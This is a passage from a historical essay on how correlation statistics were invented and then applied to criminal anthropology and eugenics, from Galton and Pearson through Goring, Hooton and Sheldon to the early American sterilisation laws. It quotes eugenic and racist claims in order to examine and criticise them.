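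Pearson traced this insight to a walk in the grounds of Naworth Castle, which he dated to 1888 in one passage and 1889 in another. Stigler (1989), in *Francis Galton's Account of the Invention of Correlation*, contrasts that story with Galton's own 1890 account and concludes that Galton saw what three problems he was already studying had in common. Zorich, in *Francis Galton December 1888*, also finds that the discovery was gradual, and that the paper announcing it contained an embarrassing number of errors.

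Galton presented *Correlations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data* to the Royal Society in December 1888. He had measured 350 men, many of them students barely over 21, at his laboratory in South Kensington. He expressed each measurement as its distance from the median, using half the distance between the lower and upper quartiles as his unit. This unit was 0.56 inches for the forearm, measured from elbow to fingertip, and 1.75 inches for height.

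In these units, the average deviation in height was 0.8 times any given deviation in forearm length, and the same factor held in the other direction. Men whose forearms were 0.56 inches longer than the median were on average 1.4 inches taller than the median height. Men 1.75 inches taller than the median had forearms that were on average about 0.45 inches longer than the median. Galton called the factor r. He found it to be 0.9 for height and the height of the knee, 0.7 for height and the length of the middle finger, and 0.35 for height and the length of the head.

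He also worked out how far individuals scatter around such averages. Their spread is √(1 − r²) times that of the whole group. With r at 0.8, men with the same forearm length still vary in height 60 per cent as much as men in general. With r at 0.35, as for head length and height, the figure is 94 per cent, so knowing a man's head length hardly narrows the range of his possible heights.

### Five men worked by hand

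Galton read his coefficient off the slope of a line drawn through the middle values. Weldon and the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed formulas, some of them so crude, according to Zorich, that the result could be worse than a guess. Pearson's formula of 1896 displaced them. It uses the mean in place of the middle value:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two measurements, x̄ and ȳ are their means, and Σ means "add up over everybody". The top of the fraction is large and positive when people who are above average on one measurement tend to be above average on the other. The bottom rescales the result so that it always falls between −1 and 1. Take five invented men:

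| Man | Forearm, cm | Height, cm | Forearm minus mean | Height minus mean | Product | Forearm difference squared | Height difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 168 | −2 | −3 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 45 | 165 | −1 | −6 | 6 | 1 | 36 |
| C | 46 | 174 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 47 | 171 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 48 | 177 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 230 | 855 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 10 | 90 |

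The mean forearm is 46 centimetres and the mean height is 171. The products of each person's two deviations from these means add up to 24. The squared deviations add up to 10 for forearm and 90 for height, which multiply to 900, and the square root of 900 is 30. So r is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8.

Swapping the columns, so that height comes first and forearm second, leaves the coefficient at 0.8 because multiplication gives the same answer in either order. Man A's product becomes −3 times −2 instead of −2 times −3, which is still 6, and 90 times 10 is still 900. The slope, however, does depend on the order. In this table each extra centimetre of forearm goes with an average of 2.4 centimetres of height (24 divided by 10), while each extra centimetre of height goes with an average of only about 0.27 centimetres of forearm (24 divided by 90).

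For this reason r cannot show whether either of two things causes the other. In the invented firm, if a furrowed brow is scored as 1 and a smooth one as 0, and dismissal for theft is scored in the same way, r is 0.30 across all 200 workers. It is 0 among yard workers alone and among office workers alone.

In 1899 Pearson and two colleagues warned that pooling male and female skulls could create a correlation that hardly existed within either sex. He also noticed, as Galton probably had not, that r can be zero even when two measurements are related. If five people score −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on one test and the squares of those numbers on another, the first score determines the second exactly, but r is 0 because the relation does not follow a straight line.

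### Description without explanation

Galton wrote in the opening of his 1888 paper, reproduced in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, that correlation between two organs "must be the consequence" of causes they have in common. Pearson set out a more radical view in *The Grammar of Science* (1892).

Pearson argued that people know only their sense impressions. They perceive that some impressions regularly follow others, but they never perceive anything forcing them to. Calling one impression the cause of another therefore only records a routine. For Pearson, a scientific law is a short summary of many such routines, which describes the world without explaining it. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, describes how bodies change their motion but not why. Pearson applied this principle so strictly that he denied atoms existed, and according to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay*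 (2018), he gave up this view only in the third edition of *The Grammar of Science*, in 1911.

Pearson later treated correlation as the general case and strict causation as the exception, a theoretical limit of perfect correlation that real measurements only approach. He wrote in 1930 that no two physical experiments ever give exactly the same number, because the physicist cannot include the vast range of minor contributory causes.

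This approach suited the study of heredity around 1890. A father's height is one influence among many on his son's, and nobody could isolate the others or say what passed from parent to child. *Karl Pearson and the Logic of Science* (2019) recounts that Galton started from the idea that tiny particles carry traits between generations, then gave up such causal theories for statistical models. With r he could measure family resemblance without knowing the mechanism.

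But Pearson's principle also had drawbacks. After biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas in 1900, Pearson objected to Mendel's hereditary "factors", which biologists now call genes. The historians Jackson and Weidman (2005) give two reasons in *The Origins of Scientific Racism*: Mendel's traits came in separate kinds instead of varying continuously, and nobody could observe the factors.

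Pearson also went beyond description, writing that r represents the degree of relationship between variables, "or of partial causality". This is wrong because furrows and theft have a correlation of 0.30 in the invented firm, although neither contributes to the other.

A description of how children resemble their parents is enough to predict the next generation if nothing changes. But a eugenicist wants to change who has children, and so needs to know whether the resemblance comes from heredity or upbringing, because selective breeding would not remove a difference that homes and schools produce. Legislators who later passed eugenic laws also needed to know this, and could not learn it from r. Pearson became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics in 1911. According to MacTutor, the university offered him the chair in keeping with Galton's wishes.

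### Weldon's crabs

Weldon is the other biometrician whom critics quote as an enemy of theory. In 1895 he published an attempt to measure the death rate among shore crabs due to "selective destruction" with respect to one dimension of the shell. Andrews and colleagues quote him as wanting truths about nature "without introducing any theory", and place him beside Galton and Pearson as a forerunner of today's claims that data can speak for themselves.

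In context, Weldon's wish was only to do without a theory of the physiological function of the organs he measured. Naturalists of the time often guessed what a horn or a spine was for and then explained its evolution from the guess. Weldon thought he could skip the guess by measuring whether animals with unusual dimensions died sooner. This was a reasonable way to avoid speculation, but it still depended on Darwin's theory of natural selection, without which he would have had no reason to compare death rates across shell sizes or to call the difference selective.

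The philosopher Charles Pence's 2011 article *Describing our whole experience* compares Pearson's and Weldon's reasons for using statistics. On Pence's reading, Pearson wanted to reduce enormously varied biological data to formulas simple enough for a mind to grasp, as his view of scientific laws required. Weldon wanted to preserve the variety. He distrusted accounts that described an ideal specimen and ignored the animals that departed from it, and statistics let him describe them all. Pence stresses that the two nevertheless settled on the same tools.

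Andrews and colleagues also cite Pence for Pearson's opinion that theorising about the material basis of heredity would only damage the progress of the science. This was a stronger position than Weldon's. Weldon left out a theory of what a shell is for but could have returned to it later, whereas Pearson thought the search for underlying causes was a mistake in principle.

### Who wrote "without any theory"

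Papers on machine learning now cite a line about gathering facts without theory as evidence in the dispute over whether prediction needs theory. Andrews and colleagues present it as Galton's belief that good research means "gathering as many facts as possible without any theory or general principle". Sublime presents the same words as a belief of physiognomists and eugenicists in general.

The words come from Jackson and Weidman, not Galton, and describe what most nineteenth-century British scientists, following Francis Bacon, considered good science. Jackson and Weidman do say that Galton claimed to follow this method strictly and seemed to be avid about it, so the critics have not invented his reputation. But the same passage mentions Darwin, who also stressed collecting facts first, although he already had natural selection in mind and was looking for examples of it.

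Galton comes closest to the ideal of unprejudiced observation in a passage about schoolchildren in *Inquiries into Human Faculty*. He wanted schoolmasters to study character "wholly without prejudice, as a pure matter of observation", as if the children were the plants and animals of an entirely new land. This was advice to others rather than an account of his own practice, and on the same page he describes "the ideal criminal" as a man almost without conscience, with vicious instincts and very weak self-control.

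Galton had used nearly the same description in 1877, before he made any composites. He told the anthropologists of the British Association that August that it was "easy to show that the criminal nature tends to be inherited". Pearson, who reprints the passage, adds that Galton then cited the Jukes, a New York family whose history of crime the state's prison association had published the year before. Such a family history cannot separate biological inheritance from the effects of poverty, neglect or parental example.

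Galton admitted that criminals' wandering habits, illegitimate unions and lies made their descent hard to trace. He also remarked that women who spend their best years in prison cannot have many children, which would make it hard for a criminal class to maintain its numbers by birth alone. He therefore proposed a second hereditary group from which, he said, the criminal population receives recruits. He described this group as healthy and prolific but "exceedingly ill suited to play a respectable part in our modern civilisation".

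Galton's way of sorting the photographs also meant that his expectations could influence the result. Pearson describes how Galton took only men serving long sentences and divided them into three groups: murder, manslaughter and burglary; felony and forgery; and sexual offences. He then tentatively rearranged the pictures until "natural classes" of face began to appear, and he believed that the three groups contained these classes in different proportions. He had no rule for when to stop, and he did not have someone who was unaware of the crimes sort a fresh set of photographs.

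Pearson defends Galton by saying that the composites were meant to find out whether mental and facial characteristics go together. That was an open question, and a null result could have counted against Galton. But Galton took the inheritance of criminal nature as established, so he did not reconsider it when he failed to find a criminal face. He repeated the claim almost word for word in 1883.

Galton chose height for his main study of family likeness, partly because it depended little on "differences of bringing up", as he explained in *Galton on Regression*. That was sensible for isolating heredity, but it also means that his results provide little evidence about crime or intelligence, where upbringing may matter a great deal.

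Galton had sometimes accepted much weaker evidence about ability. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he placed Black people at least two grades below "Anglo-Saxons". Jackson and Weidman quote the evidence he gave, which consisted of books that mentioned Black servants in America and his own impressions from travelling in Africa.

### Heads, degrees and brothers

Biometry could nevertheless overturn a physiognomist's expectations. Lee, Lewenz and Pearson (1903), in *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man*, compared the bodies of about 1,000 Cambridge graduates with their degrees, treating those who took honours as the more intelligent. They found the following coefficients:

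| Measurement | r with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Length of head | 0.09 |
| Breadth of head | 0.05 |
| Weight | 0.05 |
| Height | −0.01 |
| Strength of pull | −0.05 |

Even the largest of these correlations narrows the spread of ability by less than half of one per cent. The researchers concluded that nobody could predict an individual's intellectual capacity from these physical characters "with even a moderate degree of probability". When a critic proposed dividing head size by height, they recalculated the correlations and found them slightly smaller.

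Cambridge graduates have a narrow range of ability, which tends to weaken correlations, and a degree class is a rough measure of intelligence. But Lee and colleagues also had data on 2,005 schoolboys, whose abilities ranged more widely, and the correlation between intelligence and the height of the head was only 0.016. The French researchers Vaschide and Pelletier had reported such a relation in 1901 after comparing ten intelligent children with ten unintelligent ones at each age. Lee and colleagues replied that the same reasoning could show that the heads of intelligent girls decrease in height between the ages of 9 and 11. Charles Goring later applied the same kind of statistics to Lombroso's claims about convicts.

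Another critic suggested that bad measurements had hidden the true correlation. Lee and colleagues answered that the same school data showed high correlations between brothers in both head size and intelligence, and that careless work would have pushed those towards zero too. This was a good answer, but they called the resemblance between brothers "collateral heredity", even for intelligence. Brothers usually grow up in the same home and often attend the same school, which could have produced an equally high coefficient.

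## Statistical tests of the criminal type, 1913 to 1951

The Paris congress proposed a comparison of criminals with honest people in 1889, and it eventually took place in England. Lombroso-Ferrero (1914), in *Charles Goring's the English Convict*, recounts that a prison doctor named Griffiths planned to examine 3,000 convicts in sequence, starting with the first man sentenced on or after a fixed date. This kept the examiners from picking striking specimens, as Gall and Lombroso had. Charles Goring (1870–1919), who disagreed with Lombroso, took over at Parkhurst prison in 1903 and worked with Karl Pearson's laboratory. The government published his results as *The English Convict* in 1913.

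*Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957) reports that Goring and his colleagues recorded 96 traits for each of more than 3,000 convicts. Goring wrote that Lombroso's criminology was dead as a science but survived as a superstition. He wanted to replace it with a science "truly accurate, and unbiased by prejudice".

Goring's first objection was to judging criminals by eye. To show how misleading this was, he compared a composite of 30 imaginative drawings of criminals with a composite of 30 outlines taken from photographs of prisoners. *The PARKHURST prisoners & anthropometry* (2008) identifies the drawings as Havelock Ellis's. The two composites looked markedly different. The smoothing that had made Galton's convicts look better cannot explain the difference, because Goring averaged both sets. The drawings must have shared features that the prisoners lacked.

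### Measuring convicts against each other

Goring supposed that everyone has some constitutional tendency towards crime, which he called the "criminal diathesis". He could not measure it directly, so he inferred it from convictions and imprisonment. For many traits he had no figures for people outside prison, so he compared convicts with each other. He grouped them by offence (violence, damage to property, theft and burglary, sexual offences, and fraud) and graded them by how often they had been convicted and what share of the time since their first conviction they had spent in prison. He reasoned that if outward signs revealed the diathesis, they should be more marked in convicts with worse records.

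He found almost no relation between physical traits and type of crime. Only six of the 37 traits had a coefficient above 0.15. The average was 0.107, and chance alone would have given about 0.075, because this kind of coefficient cannot fall below zero. Height, weight, head circumference and the distance between the eyes were unrelated to the length or frequency of imprisonment.

Comparing convicts only with one another, however, could not reveal a trait they all shared. If every convict had the same misshapen ear, it would not vary with offence or sentence, and Goring's coefficients would miss it. He therefore also compared convicts with English and Scottish students, schoolboys, London professors, German recruits, Scottish asylum patients and men of the Royal Engineers. A New Zealand newspaper report of 1913, *HEAD OF THE CONVICT*, quotes his remark that Oxford students were "almost identical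 with criminals in mean head index", meaning the ratio of breadth to length. The convicts did have slightly smaller heads than the Engineers.

Goring knew that such groups differ in other ways. He pointed out that policemen were taller than other citizens because the force turned short men away, and that army officers were taller than their sergeants because they came from a richer class. He corrected his comparisons for age, stature and intelligence. Before comparing physique, he sorted people into four social classes and seven occupational ones so that he could compare convicts who had been labourers with other labourers. Lombroso had compared prisoners with soldiers from the same region, but had not allowed for class.

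Driver reports that critics accused Goring of removing real differences through his corrections. They had a point, because the right correction depends on what causes the differences. If convicts have small heads only because they are short, correcting for stature removes an irrelevant difference. But if a defective constitution makes a man short, gives him a small head and leads him into crime, as Lombroso might have argued, the same correction removes part of the evidence. Measurements alone cannot show which account is right. The objection is weak, though, for supposed signs of criminality that have no obvious connection with height or intelligence.

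Goring concluded that there was no physical criminal type, but he found one clear physical difference. Apart from those convicted of fraud, convicts were shorter and lighter than other people, even after he allowed for class. Thieves and burglars, who made up 90 per cent of convicts, were especially small and weak, while violent offenders were stronger than the rest. Goring thought that weak men were easier to catch and had more trouble getting honest work. He also noticed that English convicts were very different in height from those in Scotland and New South Wales, which would be unexpected if a particular height suited men to crime.

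### Intelligence by impression

Goring's most influential finding concerned intelligence. Lombroso-Ferrero reprints the figures:

| | Mentally defective | Not defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts | 95 | 853 | 948 |
| Other people | 56 | 12,157 | 12,213 |

Ten per cent of the convicts were classed as mentally defective, compared with less than half of one per cent of other people. Goring reported a correlation of 0.6553 between criminality and defective intelligence, far higher than any he had found for physical traits.

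That number depends on how it is calculated. Scoring each person 1 or 0 for intelligence and for criminality, then applying Pearson's ordinary formula to the table, gives only 0.23. Goring's figure matches the result of another of Pearson's techniques, the fourfold table. Beanblossom (1915), in a review of *The English Convict*, says Goring also used this technique in his work on heredity. It assumes that intelligence and criminality each follow a bell curve, and that the doctor and the court each mark off one end of a curve. It then estimates how closely the two underlying scales are related. The assumption of a bell curve is reasonable for intelligence, but for criminality it amounts to assuming that the diathesis exists and is distributed in that way.

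The ratings were even less reliable. Intelligence tests existed by then, but according to Driver the prison investigators relied on their impressions to sort convicts into four grades, from intelligent to imbecile. The figure for the general population drew on a survey by a Royal Commission that reported in 1908. Different people had therefore judged the two groups, and nothing ensured that they applied the same standard. The prison investigators also knew that the men they were rating were convicts.

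Later American research showed how much such judgements could vary. In *Mental Deficiency and Crime* (1931), Sutherland reviewed about 350 studies of some 175,000 offenders. The median share of offenders classed as feeble-minded fell from 51 per cent in studies from 1910–14 to 20 per cent in those from 1925–28. He thought changes in the tests were the main reason. One researcher calculated that the share in a single workhouse could range from 19 to 50 per cent, depending on which of twelve standards the tester used. When the same organisation tested schoolchildren and inmates in Rhode Island, it classed 8.6 per cent of the children and 8.4 per cent of the inmates as feeble-minded.

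Prisons also select for low intelligence, because people who are easily caught and poorly defended are more likely to end up there. Sutherland cites 574 people in New York who faced serious charges. Twelve per cent of them were mentally defective, but the share rose to 16 per cent among those convicted. Courts then sent 82 per cent of the defective convicts to institutions, compared with 65 per cent of convicts overall. Goring's gap between convicts, 10 per cent of whom were defective, and the general population, at half of one per cent, therefore cannot be taken at face value, although these American figures do not prove that his convicts were as intelligent as other Englishmen. Goring attributed much crime to "natural stupidity" rather than wickedness, but his data could equally show that stupidity leads to arrest.

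### Fathers, sons and wives

Goring then asked whether criminality ran in families. He calculated that 33 per cent of convicts' sons who lived to the age of 14 would be convicted themselves, compared with 4.5 per cent of other men's sons. The correlation in criminality was 0.60 between parent and child and 0.45 between brothers. Goring concluded that men inherit a predisposition to crime about as much as they inherit physical qualities.

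Lee, Lewenz and Pearson had treated any resemblance between brothers as heredity. Goring tried to separate heredity from what he called contagion, the influence of criminal parents on their children. He argued that stealing and fraud take some learning, while arson and sexual offences take none. If sons learned crime at home, they should resemble their parents much more closely in the skilled offences. The correlation coefficients were 0.48 to 0.58 for stealing, burglary and fraud, 0.45 for damage to property and 0.50 for sexual offences. From the small difference he estimated that contagion accounted for only 0.05 to 0.1 of the correlation.

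This ingenious test measures only the teaching of criminal skills. A home can also make a boy hungry, violent or known to the police, and any of these could raise his chances of conviction for arson as much as for theft. Goring's second estimate can also miss parental influence. He took the difference between the correlations with the two parents, about 0.05, as the minimum effect of contagion. But if a father and mother influence their son equally, the difference is zero however strong their influence is.

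He added that removing a delinquent child from home early did not make reform more likely. But the authorities presumably removed children from the worst homes first, and many of those children went to reformatories, which could have harmed them.

Goring's figures for married couples further weaken the inference of heredity. The correlation in criminality between husband and wife was 0.6378, slightly higher than between parent and child, although spouses are not normally blood relations. Goring's explanation was that criminals marry each other. He noted that crime was most common about six years before the usual age of marriage, and that half of female criminals had criminal husbands while only one male criminal in eight had a criminal wife. He may have been right, but if people who share a neighbourhood and a way of life can be this similar without common ancestry, a coefficient of 0.60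 between father and son is not by itself evidence of heredity.

Goring also rejected environment as a cause of crime, but by a weaker test than he used for intelligence. He compared convicts' intelligence with that of the general population. For poor schooling, irregular work and the early death of a mother, he mostly checked whether convicts with these disadvantages had worse records than other convicts. If nearly all convicts grew up in hardship, comparing them with one another reveals little about why they became convicts. He did compare the social class of convicts with that of the general population, and found that the upper class made up 4 per cent of the population and committed 3 per cent of crimes for gain. That was his best evidence against poverty as a cause, though it too counted only convicted offenders.

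Goring drew a eugenic conclusion. He allowed that education might restrain an inherited tendency to crime and that segregating the "unfit" would reduce their opportunities to commit it. But he expected crime to continue "as long as we allow criminals to propagate", and he thought the real cure was to regulate the reproduction of people with feeble-mindedness, epilepsy, insanity or a weak social instinct.

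### Lombroso's daughter claims the victory

Lombroso-Ferrero replied with delight to *The English Convict*, writing that Goring had become "more Lombrosian than Lombroso" because he attributed crime almost entirely to the criminal's constitution rather than to circumstances. She thought his refutation was a quarrel about words, since he kept "abnormal" for things like extra fingers and called a very short man "unusual". Goring also wrote that the smallest, least intelligent and most antisocial of 13 free men would be close to the average convict. She thanked him for this test, because she thought that having to search through 13 men to find one like a criminal proved that criminals were abnormal.

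She was right that the two men agreed on more than Goring admitted. But she offered little evidence for atavism, the most distinctive part of her father's theory. She wrote that she could neither confirm nor deny Goring's failure to find many of the physical differences Lombroso had reported, partly because the two men had taken different measurements. She did cite a table in which 185 of 285 first offenders lacked a "good appearance", and took this as evidence of anomalies in three-quarters of them. The true share is 65 per cent, the table includes nobody from outside prison, and it relies on a prison officer's opinion of each man's looks, the kind of evidence Goring had set out to replace.

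Both sides said they had relied on the facts alone. Goring believed that the statistical method made conclusions independent of the investigator's preconceptions. He wrote that "our tables of figures speak for themselves", though he added that they were not the last word. Lombroso-Ferrero praised him for reporting the figures even when they contradicted him, but drew the opposite conclusion about her father. The tables could not settle the dispute because it was about what counted as abnormal and what the correlations meant. Pearson, a strong believer in measurement, wrote after Goring's death that scientific truth was "not the product of mere computation or careful observation" but came from computation and observation guided by imagination.

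### Hooton's prisoners and the Nashville firemen

The Harvard anthropologist Earnest Hooton thought Goring had been too quick to dismiss physical differences, and he looked for them on a much larger scale. He began in the Massachusetts county jails in 1926 and eventually covered ten states. He processed the data with punched cards and a mechanical sorter, a major accomplishment according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024). In 1939 he published *The American Criminal* and a popular summary, *Crime and the Man*.

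Snodgrasse (1951), in *Crime and the Constitution Human*, reports that Hooton's sample contained 17,076 people, including 10,953 inmates of prisons and reformatories and 2,004 of county jails. Hooton took 22 measurements of each person and recorded many features by eye. His main comparison was between 4,212 white prisoners who, like their parents, were born in America and only 313 people outside prison: 146 firemen from Nashville and 167 Massachusetts civilians, most of them in the militia.

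The prisoners were smaller than the civilians on 17 of 19 measurements. They averaged 11.7 pounds lighter and 1.0 centimetre shorter, with slightly narrower shoulders and chests. Hooton accepted a difference as significant if it was at least four times its "probable error". Chance alone would produce a difference that large about seven times in 1,000, so it is a poor explanation for his results. But the difference in height was small. If heights in each group had a standard deviation of 6.5 centimetres, which is typical for men, a randomly chosen prisoner would be shorter than a randomly chosen civilian only about 54 times in 100.

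The choice of civilians was a more serious problem. Fire departments and militias want fit, strong men, so Hooton made the mistake that Goring illustrated with tall policemen. The prisoners were also 3.8 years younger on average, and men tend to gain weight as they approach middle age. Hooton recognised that his control groups were too small and tried to compensate statistically, but he could not use measurements of firemen and militiamen to calculate those of the farmhands and labourers he did not examine.

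A simple check on such a study is to compare the control groups with each other. Any difference between firemen in Tennessee and militiamen in Massachusetts must come from something other than crime, such as ancestry, diet, occupation or the way each organisation recruits. If that difference is as large as the one between prisoners and civilians, crime isn't needed to explain the latter either. Hooton considered a slender build a mark of inferiority in white prisoners. Black prisoners appeared slender only when he compared them with black college students, which shows how much the choice of control group could matter.

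Other researchers also got different results when they used different comparison groups. In 1929 George Mohr and Ralph Gundlach found that convicts in Illinois were more robust than men drafted in the First World War, even after allowing for age. A later study in Chicago found black delinquents physically superior to non-delinquents from the same neighbourhoods.

Hooton also compared types of offender and reported that tall, thin men tended to murder and rob, while short, heavy men tended to commit assault and rape. First-degree murderers were 4.6 pounds heavier than prisoners in general and had deeper chests. But they were also 7.1 years older, as one would expect of men serving very long sentences, and chests often deepen with age. Hooton did check for effects of age. Age would not explain why the murderers were 1.1 centimetres taller, but differences between the states might.

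He admitted it was "well nigh incredible" that bootleggers of every race had broad noses and short faces. Selling alcohol was a federal crime in the United States only from 1920 to 1933, so a theory that linked noses to bootlegging would have to explain how men with the same inherited features could become criminals when the law changed and stop being criminals when it changed back.

Unlike Lombroso, Hooton denied that any fixed set of features could identify a criminal. He still declared that "criminals are organically inferior" and that this inferiority was the primary cause of crime. In *Crime and the Anthropologist* (1940, reprinted 1984), the sociologist Robert Merton and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu objected that he labelled whatever distinguished prisoners from civilians as inferior, and neglected social and economic differences between the groups.

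Hooton's reasoning was circular because he had no independent standard of inferiority. He counted a feature as inferior because prisoners had it, then used that inferiority to explain why they were in prison. He called the narrow jaws he found in criminals inferior, just as Lombroso had called the large jaws he found in criminals primitive. To avoid this circularity, a researcher would have to define inferiority beforehand, for example as poor health or early death, and then check whether it was more common among people with narrow jaws.

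Being short and light may well be a sign of hardship, which does not show that it is hereditary. Snodgrasse points out that most of Hooton's signs of inferiority looked like symptoms of poor growth, which underfeeding and neglect can cause. Hooton called environment "the universal alibi for failure", yet he conceded that poor surroundings had much to do with crime among black Americans. He gave no good reason for treating white prisoners differently. His remedy for crime was the "extirpation of the physically, mentally, and morally unfit" or their complete segregation.

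### Sheldon's body types

William Sheldon, an American psychologist and physician, classified the whole body instead of looking for separate defects. He rated each physique from 1 to 7 on three components: endomorphy (soft roundness), mesomorphy (muscle and heavy bone) and ectomorphy (a thin, delicate build). A man in the middle on all three was rated 4-4-4. Sheldon developed the scheme from standardised photographs of 4,000 college men, and trained raters working independently usually agreed. The scheme improved on Lombroso's open-ended list of anomalies because its scales were fixed and covered everyone.

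In *Varieties of Delinquent Youth* (1949), Sheldon described 200 boys at a rehabilitation home in Boston. Their average ratings were 3.5 for endomorphy (fatness), 4.6 for mesomorphy (muscularity) and 2.7 for ectomorphy (thinness), whereas the three ratings were about equal in his college men. The students made a poor comparison group because they were better off and had probably done less physical work. Build was also less permanent than Sheldon supposed. When researchers put 34 conscientious objectors on a near-starvation diet in the 1940s, their average mesomorphy rating fell by a quarter and their average endomorphy rating by half.

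Goring's thieves and Hooton's prisoners had been undersized, but Sheldon's delinquents were sturdy and of about average height. He still attributed delinquency to bad heredity, as Goring and Hooton had, and concluded that controlling crime came down to "the practical matter of selective breeding". Measurements of offenders' bodies do not support a theory that attributes crime to bad heredity whether the offenders are weak or strong.

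In a critique published in 1951, after his death, Sutherland objected that Sheldon had graded the boys by how disappointing their behaviour was instead of by the laws they had broken. In the scores that Snodgrasse reprints, Sheldon's total for delinquency averaged 5.7 points, of which persistent misbehaviour without a medical or psychiatric excuse contributed only 0.6. Most of the rest came from low intelligence, poor health and psychiatric problems, so a boy with these problems could score as highly delinquent without having stolen anything. Some also came from traits Sheldon considered typical of the opposite sex.

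Sutherland also had a professional stake in the argument. Laub and Sampson (1991), in *The Sutherland-Glueck Debate*, argue that his attacks on another research team, Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, were partly an attempt to claim the study of crime for sociology, and that his own theory left no room for explanations based on individual differences. His complaint about William Sheldon's label was still sound, but a better label might not have removed the association with build. The 16 boys William Sheldon singled out for "primary criminality" were the most muscular group, with an average of 5.4 for mesomorphy. The group was small, and the researchers who chose it had also rated the boys' bodies. Even a real association could have a social cause, since a strong boy may do better in street fights or look more dangerous to a judge.

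## Eugenic law and character analysis in hiring, 1907 to 1945

Goring, Hooton and Sheldon all thought the cure for crime was to control who had children, and some governments were already trying it. In March 1907 Indiana passed the world's first compulsory eugenic sterilisation law. It let state institutions sterilise "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists" if a panel of doctors and the institution's board agreed. Harry Sharp, a doctor at a state reformatory, had begun performing vasectomies on inmates in 1899, eight years before the law authorised it. About a dozen American states had passed similar laws by 1913, when Goring published *The English Convict*.

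Eugenicists relied mainly on family histories and, later, on mental tests. None of these laws required anyone to examine a face, so eugenics is only partly linked to physiognomy. But in both, people recorded an impression of someone as a category, which others then treated as a fact about that person's inherited nature.

### Fieldworkers, trait codes and pedigree charts

The Eugenics Record Office, which the biologist Charles Davenport founded in 1910 at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, was the main American collector of such facts. *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)* calls it the centre of the American eugenics movement. Its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, had previously studied thoroughbred horse breeding. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO) Collection* (2012), the staff studied the heredity of "feeble mindedness"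 and alcoholism and proposed that pauperism was also inherited.

The office trained more than 250 fieldworkers, most of them young women. A fieldworker usually started with someone in an asylum, a prison or a home for the feeble-minded, then visited relatives, neighbours and doctors to ask about the rest of the family, including members long dead. In one training exercise, which survives in the archives of Truman State University, fieldworkers traced a single trait through a family.

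Davenport and Laughlin standardised the results. Eugenics Archive's *Family Trait Forms* describes a "Record of Family Traits" that combined a genealogy with a long list of medical, physical, mental and temperamental qualities. Davenport's *Trait Book* gave each quality a number. Chess-playing ability was 4598, in which 4 stood for a mental trait, 5 for general mental ability, 9 for skill at games and 8 for chess. On the pedigree charts, squares represented men and circles women, and letters marked each person as normal (N), feeble-minded (F), alcoholic (A) or sexually immoral (Sx).

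Standard forms made the records look alike without making the judgements behind them comparable. If a neighbour remembered a man as slow, and a psychologist judged his great-niece feebleminded after an hour of testing, the chart would mark both with an F. The forms could also turn a social position into a biological trait. One family's sheet, listed in the Eugenics Archive, recorded the inheritance of "civic leadership, combined with religious leadership". Leading families often pass on money, schooling and positions in the church, and a pedigree chart would show the same pattern whether or not they passed on relevant genes.

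Davenport searched the charts for the ratios that Mendel had found in peas. He and the psychologist Henry Goddard believed that feeble-mindedness was recessive, so two feeble-minded parents should have only feeble-minded children. Goddard's charts matched this prediction almost perfectly. But the fieldworkers knew what the theory predicted, and they often had to decide from hearsay whether a child of two such parents was normal.

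The most severe early critic was David Heron of Pearson's laboratory, which supported eugenics. In 1913 he examined the American work on mental defect and concluded that the investigators had collected the data badly and tabulated them carelessly, and that their Mendelian conclusions had "no justification whatever". Heron shared his laboratory's long-standing opposition to Mendelism, but his complaints about the records held up. In 1935 a committee reviewing the office for its funder, the Carnegie Institution, found the records unsatisfactory for studying human genetics. It pointed out that outsiders can seldom know whether somebody has self-respect or holds grudges. The office closed at the end of 1939.

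### Who counted as feeble-minded

"Feeble-minded" was a general term for people who supposedly lacked the intelligence to manage their own affairs. Goddard, who worked at a training school in Vineland, New Jersey, tried to make the term precise. He brought Alfred Binet's intelligence test from France, where Binet had designed it to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. The test gives a mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well. Goddard used "idiot" for adults with a mental age of up to two, "imbecile" for those from three to seven, and "moron", a word he invented, for those from eight to twelve.

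This was better than a neighbour's opinion, but the upper limit was far too high. When psychologists tested American recruits in the First World War, the average white recruit had a mental age of about 13, and nearly half fell into Goddard's moron range. It was implausible that so many were feeble-minded, so the scale probably did not measure what its name suggested. By 1928 Goddard had conceded that most people who scored as morons did not need to live in institutions.

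The people who applied the label still relied on appearance. Goddard thought that experienced workers, especially women, could learn to recognise feeble-mindedness from a distance. At Ellis Island in 1912 and 1913, his assistants picked people out of the passing line by sight before anyone tested them. This was physiognomy in the strict sense if they were judging the form of the face, though posture, clothes and bewilderment after an Atlantic crossing probably influenced them too. A low test score could then seem to confirm the assistant's judgement, but the immigrants took the test through interpreters, and many had never held a pencil.

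### Laughlin's model law and Carrie Buck

State courts struck down several of the early sterilisation laws, and Indiana's supreme court overturned the first in 1921 because it gave inmates no proper hearing. Laughlin responded with a model law, published in 1922, that he hoped would survive a legal challenge. It provided for notice, a hearing and an appeal. It applied to the "socially inadequate", among whom he included the feeble-minded, insane, criminal, epileptic, blind, deaf and deformed, as well as alcoholics, people with chronic infectious diseases, orphans, tramps and paupers.

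Laughlin's model law was a draft for the states, which adapted it as they liked. Andrews and colleagues write that it was enshrined in United States legislation, but Congress never enacted it. Virginia passed a narrower version in 1924. Officials there then arranged a test case and chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old inmate of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded.

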